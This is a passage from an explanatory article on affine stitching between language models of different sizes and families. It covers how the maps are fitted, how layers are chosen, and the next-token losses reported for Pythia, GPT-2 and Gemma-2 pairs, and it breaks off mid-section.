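# Affine stitching between language models of different sizes and families

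## What does it mean to stitch one language model into another?

Affine stitching joins two separately trained language models into a single working one. The first layers of one model (the front model) process the text. A small fitted map, the stitch, converts the resulting internal vectors, and the last layers of the other model (the back model) use the converted vectors to finish the prediction. The map is affine, which means it multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. Neither model's weights change.

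Stitching matters mostly to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks. If the stitched model predicts text about as well as the two original models, that is some evidence that the originals store information in similar ways. The same map can also transfer tools between models, so a laboratory could build a resource-intensive tool on a small model and move it to a large one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families.

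### From text to prediction

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. All three families are Transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that moves information from one token position to another and a second part that transforms the vector at each position separately.

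Each layer in a Transformer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth each position holds the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers exchange information. The number of coordinates in the vector is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and GPT-2 medium a width of 1,024. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

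The usual measure of quality is the next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Chen and colleagues measured 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium on a collection of web text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-2 small has a perplexity of about 21.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among 21 or 22 tokens. GPT-2 medium has a perplexity of about 16.

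### Why the vectors need converting

The residual stream from halfway through one model cannot be passed directly into another. If the models have different widths, the vector is the wrong size, for example 768 numbers where the next layer expects 1,024. Direct transfer also fails when the widths match, and an example with two coordinates shows why.

Suppose that a model has width two and that, for some token, the vector in its residual stream is (3, 1). The next layer multiplies this vector coordinate by coordinate with its weights, (2, 1), and adds the results to get 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. If we rotate both the vector and the weights by ninety degrees, so that each pair (x, y) becomes (−y, x), the vector is (−1, 3), the weights are (−1, 2), and the layer still computes (−1)·(−1) + 2·3 = 7. Anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the two versions apart. But if the rotated layer receives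 the original vector, it computes (−1)·3 + 2·1 = −1 instead of 7. Rotating the vector before it enters the layer fixes this, and that rotation is a stitch.

The same holds for a full-size model. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's function unchanged. The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it favors no particular set of coordinates, and two models that start from different random weights have no reason to end up with the same one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model whose normalization step treats all coordinates alike. They applied a random rotation to all of these matrices. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation and hardly changed.

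The reason for that experiment was that a few coordinates in trained Transformers regularly hold values far larger than the rest, up to twenty times larger, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent. Elhage and colleagues ruled out several explanations and provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no such coordinates. This changes little for stitching. Adam may favor the axes over other directions, but it treats all the axes alike, so it does not determine which axis will carry which information, and two models can have outlier coordinates in different places.

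In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had to fit a conversion before one model could continue the other's computation, even though the two models share a tokenizer, a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32 layers. These are about the easiest conditions available for stitching.

### Where the method comes from

Stitching began with image recognition. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested whether two networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with the first layers of other networks and trained a linear "stitching layer" to connect the two parts. They called the results Franken-CNNs, after convolutional neural networks, the standard kind for images at the time. AlexNet alone mislabeled 43% of the test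 images. With another network's first layers and no stitching layer, the error rose above 99%. With a stitching layer after the first convolutional layer, it fell back to 43%, whichever network the first part came from.

Stitching at deeper layers gave higher error, and the increase depended on the training data. At the fifth convolutional layer, the error was 50% with a front part trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and 65% with one trained on pictures of places. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that early layers compute a generic code for images, while later layers are specialized for the network's task.

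The method attracted new interest in 2021, when Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to test two opposing scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-trained network has its own incompatible internals, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same ones. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the joined network minus the error of the back network on its own. Their results were much closer to the Anna Karenina scenario. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5 when networks trained with human labels were joined to networks trained without them. In some cases the penalty was negative because a front part trained on more data improved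 the back network, an effect that a symmetric similarity score cannot show.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose a weak connecting layer. Without one, even two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons would fail to connect. Fully retraining the back network would defeat the purpose of the test, because the network can adapt to nearly any input; they found that this approach could fail to distinguish a trained front part from a random one. A simple connecting layer can realign the vectors and do little else. As a check, they stitched a network with random weights onto a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at the deeper layers.

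At about the same time, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) showed that one affine layer is often enough to stitch two networks together. The experiments used pairs of image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For ResNet-20, a small classifier with ten output classes, the stitched network came close to the original's accuracy at most joints and kept 80% of it at the worst one. Without any conversion, the average cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the back network's own was 4.69 nats, which is worse than the 2.30 nats that come from assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

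Csiszárik and colleagues also distinguished representational similarity, measured by comparing the two networks' vectors with some statistic, from functional similarity, which is whether network B can perform its task using network A's vectors. Earlier work had tended to treat these as one question. The two can disagree, as high-performing stitches sometimes scored differently on the standard statistics. A stitch therefore needs to be tested inside the running model, whether it was fitted by matching vectors or by training on the final prediction.

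### Feature directions and the tools built on them

The map gained a second use with language models. Much interpretability work assumes that a model represents a property of the text, such as "this is French" or "a list has just ended", as a direction in the residual stream. When the property is present, the residual stream vector has a large component along that direction. Chen and colleagues call such properties features and treat the assumption as a useful approximation, since other researchers have found features that a single direction cannot capture.

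Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find feature directions without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE is a small network with a dictionary of many more directions than the model's vectors have coordinates. For example, some of the SAEs that Chen and colleagues trained for Pythia-160m have 32,768 directions for vectors of 768 coordinates. The encoder computes a number for each direction and sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its number, then adds the results and an offset. The SAE is trained to make this sum close to the original vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to extract many features that people could interpret from a one-layer Transformer.

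A probe is a simple classifier, often just a list of weights and a threshold, trained on internal vectors to detect one chosen property. A steering vector changes what the model does. To make a model answer in another language, Chen and colleagues took the average internal vector over text in that language, subtracted the average over English text, and scaled the difference to length one. While the model was answering, they fixed the component of its internal vectors along this direction at the value typical of the target language.

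All these tools consist of vectors in the coordinates of one model, so a probe trained on GPT-2 small is useless on GPT-2 medium. But a map that converts the residual stream from one model to the other can in principle convert the tools as well.

### The wager behind a simple map

Stitching is interesting because if a sufficiently simple map can connect two models, that suggests they encode information similarly. The map has to be simple so that it can't compute much itself. An affine map can rotate, stretch, shift and discard, but it can't compute an exclusive or. For example, the front model might have one direction for "this is a question" and another for "this is in French", while the back model's output depends on whether exactly one of the two is true. No affine map can compute that from the two directions, so if the back model receives it, the front model must already have represented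 it in some form. A large nonlinear network between the models could compute it, so successful stitching would then be little evidence about the front model. However, an affine map is simple in form, not in size (a matrix between two language models has hundreds of thousands of entries or more), and a low loss can have causes other than a shared encoding.

The wager is about what the literature calls universality, which has a strong and a weak form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits (the connected pieces of computation that use them) arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles but that each model carries them out in a somewhat arbitrary way. Chughtai and colleagues tested this on small networks with an exactly known task,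 such as finding the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as doing two given shuffles one after the other. All the networks learned the same general method, which represents shuffles as matrices and multiplies them. But several sets of matrices can do the job, and networks with different random starts varied in which sets they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues count this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

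Work on language models has slightly shifted the meanings of weak and strong universality. Chen and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models of different sizes trained on the same data share many features, and strong universality to mean that good models learn the same representations throughout. They think the strongest version is unlikely. A stitch needs at least weak universality in this sense, and not only common principles, because the converted vectors must contain the particular features the back model relies on.

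How similar two language models look depends on what is compared. According to the survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random weights, while studies of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features report high similarity, even across model sizes and architectures. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which may hide what the models have in common. An affine map compares whole spaces of directions, so individual neurons don't need to match.

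### One sentence through a stitched model

Chen and colleagues joined GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium near the middle of each. For example, the tokenizer splits the text "The capital of France is" into five tokens. GPT-2 small, the front model, looks up its vector for each token and runs the first six of its twelve layers. This produces five vectors of 768 numbers, each of which now contains information from the tokens before it.

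The stitch then multiplies each of the five vectors by the same matrix *P*, with 768 rows and 1,024 columns, and adds the same offset *b* of 1,024 numbers, so a vector *h* becomes *hP* + *b*. The stitch has about 787,000 fitted numbers, while GPT-2 medium has several hundred million weights. It handles each position separately, so only the layers before and after it can move information from "France" to "is".

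GPT-2 medium receives the five converted vectors as if its own first ten layers had produced them, and only its remaining fourteen layers run. Attention in those layers uses all five converted vectors, so a bad conversion at "France" can spoil the prediction at "is". The unembedding of GPT-2 medium then gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with " Paris" near the top. To generate longer text, one appends the chosen token and repeats the procedure. This is straightforward because the two models share a tokenizer, so the fourth position is "France" for both.

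Running a large text through the joined model gives its next-token loss, which can be compared with the loss of GPT-2 medium alone. The joined model is an upward stitch, from the narrower model into the wider one. A downward stitch starts in GPT-2 medium and finishes in GPT-2 small, and it needs its own map, with 1,024 rows and 768 columns. An upward map can preserve all the information in the 768 coordinates, in which case some downward map undoes it exactly, but a downward map has to discard some of the information in the 1,024 coordinates, and no affine map back up can restore it.

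## How is an affine map between two models fitted?

To fit the matrix *P* and the offset *b*, a researcher runs the same text, which needs no labels, through both models and stores each model's residual stream vector at the chosen layer for every token position. The researcher then looks for the *P* and *b* that turn the front model's vectors into the back model's with the smallest error.

### Pairing the vectors

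The sentence "The capital of France is" gives five pairs, one for each token. The fourth pair is GPT-2 small's vector for "France" and GPT-2 medium's vector for the same token. Both vectors also carry information from the earlier tokens, so "France" in a different sentence gives a different pair. Stacking many pairs produces two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per token position. *X* has a column for each coordinate of the front model's vectors, and *Y* has a column for each coordinate of the back model's vectors.

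Chen and colleagues built these tables from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages made to resemble GPT-2's training data. They used the first 180,000 samples for fitting and the next 1,000 for testing. Samples were 512 tokens long, or 128 for the Gemma models because of limited computing power. This gave about 92 million fitting positions for the smaller models and 23 million for Gemma. They masked all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, so the fit does not constrain the map at those positions.

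### Choosing the layers

Models of different depths have no obvious layer-by-layer correspondence. Chen and colleagues picked a layer of the smaller model more or less arbitrarily and compared it with every layer of the larger one. For the comparison they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced. It works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of text through both models and collect the vectors at the two layers. Any direction in a model's residual stream now gives one number per token, the component of the vector along that direction.
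2. In each model separately, find the directions along which the vectors vary most. Keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance and drop the rest.
3. Among the remaining directions, find one in each model such that the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one model runs out of directions.
4. Average the correlations. The closer the average is to 1, the better a linear map can relate the two layers.

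Rotating, stretching or shifting either set of vectors doesn't change the result of the third step, and an affine stitch can undo exactly these differences. Stretching can change the result of the second step, because it can move a direction across the 99% line. The second step is still useful because a correlation gives a low-variance direction as much weight as a high-variance one, and Raghu and colleagues argue that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. In an image classifier, they found that 25 of the directions selected by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer.

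The best match for layer 3 of Pythia-70m was layer 4 of Pythia-160m. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small it was layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B it was layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Both Gemma layers are a little more than three quarters of the way through their models, but the Pythia match pairs a layer halfway through the smaller model with one a third of the way through the larger.

SVCCA compares vectors rather than predictions, so the layer with the highest score doesn't necessarily give the joined model with the lowest loss. *KLAS* (2026) instead uses a linear probe to read a next-token distribution from each candidate layer, and joins two Llama models where these distributions are similar. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) skips the search and uses the layer at about 44% of each model's depth.

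### The least-squares solution

Let *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* be the front and back vectors at position *i*, written as rows. Ridge regression chooses *P* and *b* to minimize

Σᵢ ‖*xᵢP* + *b* − *yᵢ*‖² + λ‖*P*‖²

The first part of the loss is the total squared error over all positions. The second is the sum of the squared entries of *P*, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets to discourage large entries. With λ = 0, the fit is ordinary least squares.

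The offset is easy to find. For any fixed *P*, the derivative of the total with respect to *b* is 2Σᵢ(*xᵢP* + *b* − *yᵢ*), and this is zero when

*b* = *ȳ* − *x̄P*

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average front and back vectors. So the best offset always sends the average front vector to the average back vector. Substituting it into the total removes *b* and leaves the problem of predicting *yᵢ* − *ȳ* from *xᵢ* − *x̄*. If *X* and *Y* now stand for the tables after subtracting each column's average, the solution is

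*P* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *X*ᵀ*Y* measures how each front coordinate varies with each back coordinate, and the inverse corrects for the front coordinates varying with one another.

For example, suppose both models have width one, the front values at three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the back values are 5, 7 and 9. Subtracting the averages, 2 and 7, leaves −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. Then *X*ᵀ*X* is 2 and *X*ᵀ*Y* is 4. Without a penalty, *P* = 4/2 = 2 and *b* = 7 − 2·2 = 3, which fits all three points exactly. With λ = 2, *P* = 4/(2 + 2) = 1 and *b* = 7 − 1·2 = 5. The map still sends 2 to 7, but sends 3 to 8 instead of 9.

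The penalty worsens the fit on the data at hand but makes the map more stable. If there are fewer positions than front coordinates, *X*ᵀ*X* has no inverse and infinitely many maps fit equally well. If some front coordinates nearly duplicate others, the inverse exists but magnifies noise. Ridge regression handles both cases by shrinking the map most along directions in which the front vectors hardly vary. Along a principal direction whose squared deviations add up to *s*, it multiplies the least-squares answer by *s*/(*s* + λ). In the example, *s* and λ were both 2, so the factor was one half.

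Researchers often set λ to a round number. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which moves directions linked to harmful behavior from one model family to another, uses λ = 1.0. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) uses λ = 0.1 for 20 pairs of models and reports an average R² of 0.34, so the maps explained about a third of the variance of the true vectors.

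These values are hard to compare because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the vectors, which varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, on texts with the same label. With 10,000 positions, a typical direction in the Llama model would have *s* = 100, so λ = 1 would shrink the map by 1% along that direction, and by about 90% along a direction with a thousandth of the variance. In the Gemma model, the same λ would have no noticeable effect on either kind of direction.

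### Fitting both directions at once

Sadeghi and Becker separately fitted a ridge map from model A to model B and another from B to A. The second is not the inverse of the first, since no inverse exists when the widths differ, and the two regressions don't undo each other even when the widths are equal. Suppose a coordinate in A and a coordinate in B both have variance one and correlate at 0.8. The best prediction of either value is 0.8 times the other, so a round trip returns 0.64 of the original value.

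This matters for some uses of a stitch, such as moving a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which requires converting vectors down to the small model and back up again. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted the upward map *T*↑ and the downward map *T*↓ together. For a token with vector *h*A in the smaller model and *h*B in the larger one, their loss is

MSE(*T*↑(*h*A), *h*B) + MSE(*T*↓(*h*B), *h*A) + α·MSE(*T*↓(*T*↑(*h*A)), *h*A) + α·MSE(*T*↑(*T*↓(*h*B)), *h*B)

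MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the corresponding coordinates of two vectors. The first two terms are the upward and downward errors, which two separate regressions would also minimize. The last two terms penalize errors in round trips, one starting in the smaller model and one in the larger. Only the penalty for the trip starting in the smaller model can reach zero, because the downward map discards information.

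When α = 0, the loss splits into two independent least-squares problems with the exact solution above. For any other value, the loss contains products of the two matrices, so that solution no longer applies and the maps have to be found step by step. Chen and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, lowered gradually during training, and started both offsets at zero. They found that two passes over the data were enough and thought one would probably do.

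To choose α, they fitted maps with several values and compared the next-token loss of the joined models in both directions, the loss after round trips, and the loss caused by an SAE moved from the smaller model to the larger. The penalty improved the results, and they used α = 1.0 in all their experiments because it gave a good balance among these measures. This value is a practical compromise and has no special theoretical justification. Someone who needs only an upward stitch has less reason to include the penalties.

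### The size and cost of a stitch

Pythia-70m has a width of 512 and Pythia-160m a width of 768. The upward map has 512 × 768 = 393,216 matrix entries and 768 offsets. The downward map has the same number of matrix entries and 512 offsets. Together the two maps have 787,712 parameters, about half a percent of the number of weights in Pythia-160m.

Chen and colleagues estimate that fitting this stitch took 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs (individual additions and multiplications), and that training one SAE with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160m took 1.2 × 10¹⁷, roughly 85 times as many.

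The stitch figure follows from a count of matrix multiplications. Computing the loss at one position takes four, one for each one-way map and one more for each round trip, and computing the gradients takes another six. Each multiplication takes about 0.79 million operations, so each position takes about 7.9 million. Two passes over 92 million positions take just over 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The SAE figure is harder to reproduce. Chen and colleagues list 4 billion tokens for a full SAE run, for which the same kind of count gives about 10¹⁸, but their figure corresponds to about half a billion tokens. If the 10¹⁸ count is right, the stitch takes an even smaller fraction of the compute needed to train an SAE.

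Both estimates assume that the vectors are already stored. Producing them requires running the early layers of both models over the text once, which takes very roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for this pair, several times more than fitting the map.

### Matching vectors or training on predictions

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists two common ways to train a stitch. Direct matching, the approach described so far, brings the converted vectors close to the back model's own, and its loss does not involve the next token. Task-loss training adjusts the map to reduce the joined model's prediction error.

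Task-loss training directly optimizes what a stitch is for, which is letting the back model finish the computation, but Chen and colleagues decided against it because of the compute required. Every training step would have to propagate gradients through all the remaining layers of the back model, and because they fitted maps in both directions, they would have to do this for both models. For the Pythia pair, a rough count gives about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, more than sixty times what direct matching needs for the same amount of text and close to their estimate for a whole SAE. Task-loss training also needs complete sequences, because attention in the back layers uses the converted vectors at earlier positions, whereas direct matching can treat every position as a separate example.

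The two objectives also weigh errors differently. Squared error depends only on how far the converted vector is from the true one, while task-loss training weighs each error by its effect on the output. In an outlier coordinate with values twenty times larger than the rest, the same relative error adds four hundred times as much to the squared error, whether or not later layers use that coordinate. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on adds little to the squared error but can spoil the prediction.

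Training the affine map on the task loss usually makes the joined model perform better than fitting the map by least squares. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on image networks. On ResNet-20, task-loss training gave good results, while least-squares matching did clearly worse and failed badly at several layers. Task-loss training was most stable when it started from the least-squares solution, because a poor starting point can leave the map stuck in a bad local optimum. They used the back network's own output probabilities as the training target, and using the true labels instead led to the same main conclusions.

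Training the map on the task loss gives a better score but can make model comparisons less reliable. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that this training tends to produce vectors unlike any the back model normally receives. This is less of a problem when the goal is a useful model. *KLAS*, which studies the trade-off between accuracy and compute, trains joined versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on next-token prediction for ten epochs.

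An intermediate method is to compare vectors at the end of the back model instead of at the joint. In the experiments in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, this gave consistently better accuracy than matching at the joint, for two large image models and a small nonlinear stitch. It needs no labels, but the gradients must again pass through the back layers.

### Earlier affine maps in language models

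Researchers fitted affine maps within single language models before anyone stitched together models from different families. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An earlier method, the logit lens, applied the unembedding directly to the intermediate vector. This worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but failed on several other models, partly because a feature can have different directions at different depths. The tuned lens adds an affine map for each layer that converts the vector into the final layer's format before applying the unembedding.

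Belrose and colleagues described their method as stitching an intermediate layer onto the unembedding. They trained each map to match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. They didn't train on the true next token because the map might then have learned information that the model itself hadn't used. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss of accuracy.

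In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) then fitted affine maps between the layers of two models from the same family, following the tuned lens. Their general method takes an internal vector from one run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, designed to make the model describe the vector in words. They used the maps so that a larger model could describe a smaller model's vectors.

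In one test, Vicuna 13B wrote a short description of a person, place or thing using Vicuna 7B's vector for its name. The score was how much the wording overlapped with Wikipedia's description. Vicuna 13B generally scored higher than Vicuna 7B did with its own vectors, for both famous and obscure names. With Pythia models the gain was smaller, because the smaller model was already better at the task than the larger one.

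## How much next-token loss does stitching cost, and why does direction matter?

Because direct matching doesn't train on the next token, Chen and colleagues tested their maps by running the joined models on the 1,000 held-out samples of web text and measuring the next-token loss. They did this in both directions for one pair of models from each family. Their 2025 preprint gives these losses, in nats:

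| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Upward stitch | Downward stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A model that gave each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the joined GPT-2 models clearly predict text. But uniform guessing is easy to beat. *Linear operators between language model families*, an unreviewed personal repository of fitted maps, points out that the identity of the current token dominates the residual stream of any two models. A stitch that preserved little besides the current token would do much better than uniform guessing, because many tokens have a few likely successors. The original models' losses are a more demanding comparison.

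### Comparing each joined model with its two parts

Chen and colleagues report the difference in loss between each joined model and its back model as a percentage of the back model's loss. The table below adds the same difference in nats and the joined model's difference from the front model.

| Stitch | Loss | Above the back model, % | Above the back model, nats | Above the front model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
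| Pythia, upward | 3.99 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, upward | 3.08 | 11 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2, upward | 3.28 | 39 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Pythia, downward | 4.21 | 17 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| GPT-2, downward | 3.35 | 9.1 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2, downward | 2.73 | 8.3 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The percentages exaggerate some differences, because the same increase in nats is a larger percentage of a smaller original loss. The upward Gemma stitch raises loss by 39% and the upward Pythia stitch by 27%, but the increases in nats are close (0.92 and 0.85). Most of the gap in the percentages comes from Gemma-2-9B's lower original loss.

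Differences in nats don't have this problem, since the loss is a logarithm. An excess of 0.31 nats means the joined model gives the right token about 27% less probability than the back model, as a geometric average, whichever the back model. The upward Gemma stitch reduces this probability by about 60% and raises perplexity from 10.6 to 26.6.

The comparison with the front model matters most for upward stitches, where the front model is the smaller one. It shows whether the larger model's later layers can predict the next token from the smaller model's vectors better than the smaller model's own later layers do. In all three pairs, the larger model's layers did no better.

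Loss also can't show whether the joined model behaves like its back model. Suppose the back model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the next, while the joined model gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both average a loss of 1.2, but they disagree at both positions. This matters most for downward stitches, where the front model is the stronger one and may supply information that the back model never computes. *Linear operators between language model families* warns that a strong front model can even push perplexity below the back model's, which means the stitch has not reproduced the back model. For this reason, the repository also reports how far the two sets of probabilities diverge and how often the two models rank the same token first. None of Chen and colleagues' six stitches beat its back model, but the front model's strength could still be hiding part of the loss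 that stitching downward adds.

### Is the smaller model the bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues conclude that performance is "consistently bottlenecked by the worse (generally smaller) model". They think the two models use their internal spaces too differently for a linear stitch to recover the larger model's full performance.

The upward GPT-2 stitch fits this description almost perfectly. Its loss is 3.08, against 3.07 for GPT-2 small, so the last fourteen layers of GPT-2 medium did about as well with GPT-2 small's vectors as GPT-2 small's own last six layers. The other five joined models did worse than the smaller model alone, by 0.21 to 0.76 nats. The upward Pythia and Gemma stitches did worse than either model they were made from.

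An upward stitch adds 0.85 nats of loss for Pythia, 0.31 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Gemma. If the smaller model's quality determined the stitched model's loss, these increases would be about equal to the loss gaps between the smaller and larger models in each family, which are 0.46, 0.30 and 0.16 nats. Something else therefore causes most of the increase for Gemma and nearly half of it for Pythia.

The bottleneck claim holds as a limit in these six stitches, since no joined model beat the smaller model. But the method doesn't guarantee this limit, because a larger back model can get more out of a vector than the model that produced it, as Vicuna 13B generally did with Vicuna 7B's vectors.

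*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), the version published at NeurIPS, describes the representation spaces of small and large models as "highly similar", where the preprint had "similar". The GPT-2 pair's losses support the stronger wording better than any others in the preprint.

### From width two to width three

A small example shows how an upward stitch can do worse than both of the models it joins while the downward stitch adds no loss. Suppose a small model of width two and a large model of width three both have to choose between two words. The right word depends on whether the text has exactly one of two properties, being a question and being in French. At the joint, the small model's vector is (*q*, *f*), where *q* is 1 if the text is a question, *f* is 1 if it is in French, and each is 0 otherwise. Its later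 layers work out whether exactly one property is present. The large model has already done this by the joint, so its vector is (*q*, *f*, *e*), where *e* is 1 if exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise.

If the four possible kinds of text are equally common, fitting the upward map by least squares gives:

| Text | Small model's vector | Large model's vector | Converted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
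| Neither property | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Question only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| French only | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |

The map copies *q* and *f* exactly. Its best prediction for *e* is the average, 0.5, because *e* is 1 in half of the questions and half of the other texts, and in half of the French texts and half of the rest. All converted vectors therefore lie in the plane where the third coordinate is 0.5, which contains none of the large model's own vectors.

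Suppose the large model's remaining layers read only *e* and give the right word a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The small model's later layers give it 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. In the upward stitch, the large model's layers always receive *e* = 0.5 and give both words the same probability, so the loss is 0.69. This is worse than either model alone because the small model's first layers end before the step that computes *e*, and the large model's last layers begin after it.

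The downward map drops *e*, which the small model never uses, and passes on (*q*, *f*). The small model's later layers receive exactly the vectors they normally do, so the loss is 0.31, the same as for the small model alone.

Upward stitching fails for two separate reasons. The first is rank. A matrix that turns two coordinates into three can reach only a plane, however it is fitted. This limit would do no harm if *e* were the sum of *q* and *f*, because the large model's vectors would then all lie in a single plane and the map could reproduce them exactly. Similarly, a map from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium can reach only a 768-dimensional slice of the 1,024-dimensional space. The second reason is that the small model has not yet computed what the later layers need in a form that an affine map can use.

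Real downward stitches increase next-token loss by 0.21 to 0.61 nats, and a change to the example shows one way this can happen. A layer can erase information from the residual stream by adding its opposite. Suppose the large model erases *f* once it has computed *e*, so that its vector is (*q*, 0, *e*). The small model needs *f*, which is 1 when exactly one of *q* and *e* is 1, and no affine map can compute that. The downward map then outputs the average, 0.5, and the small model's later layers can't tell the two words apart. So a wider front model is not always enough, because its vectors must also contain what the narrower model reads in a form that an affine map can extract.

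### Maps up and straight back

Chen and colleagues also measured round trips. In the round trip from the smaller model, the upward map converts the vector, the downward map immediately converts it back, and the smaller model runs its remaining layers. No layer of the larger model runs at all. The round trip from the larger model works the same way in reverse. The resulting losses, with the increase over the unmodified model in brackets, are:

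| Pair | Smaller model, up and back | Larger model, down and back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.62 (+0.02) | 3.29 (+0.15) |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 (0.00) | 2.81 (+0.04) |
| Gemma-2 | 2.53 (+0.01) | 2.66 (+0.30) |

Starting from the smaller model, the round trip raises the loss by less than 1% in every pair. The upward map therefore preserves nearly everything the smaller model uses in its later layers, but the larger model may still be unable to use the converted vectors. In the example, the round trip takes (*q*, *f*) to (*q*, *f*, 0.5) and back to (*q*, *f*) without error, although the upward stitch fails completely. Even a random matrix would pass this test. If one with 512 rows and 768 columns converted Pythia-70m's vectors, its rows would almost certainly be linearly independent, so a second matrix could undo it exactly. Pythia-70m's loss would then not change, even though Pythia-160m would receive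 noise.

Chen and colleagues also penalized round-trip errors directly in the fitting objective, so a low round-trip loss is partly a result of that penalty.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* uses a similar control for image models, called Self-Stitch. It inserts the stitch layer into each model on its own, at the same position as in the joined model, to check whether an improvement comes only from the extra trainable layer. Both Self-Stitch and a round trip return the vectors to the model they came from, so neither tests whether another model's layers can use them.

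### How much of the upward cost comes from the narrower width?

The round trip from the larger model is more informative. It maps the larger model's vector down to the smaller model's width and back up, so the larger model finishes its computation with a vector that has lost some of its dimensions. The upward stitch uses the same upward map, so both produce vectors in the same affine subspace of the larger model's space, but the round trip starts from the larger model's own vector and the upward stitch starts from the smaller model's.

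This makes it possible to split the upward cost roughly into two parts:

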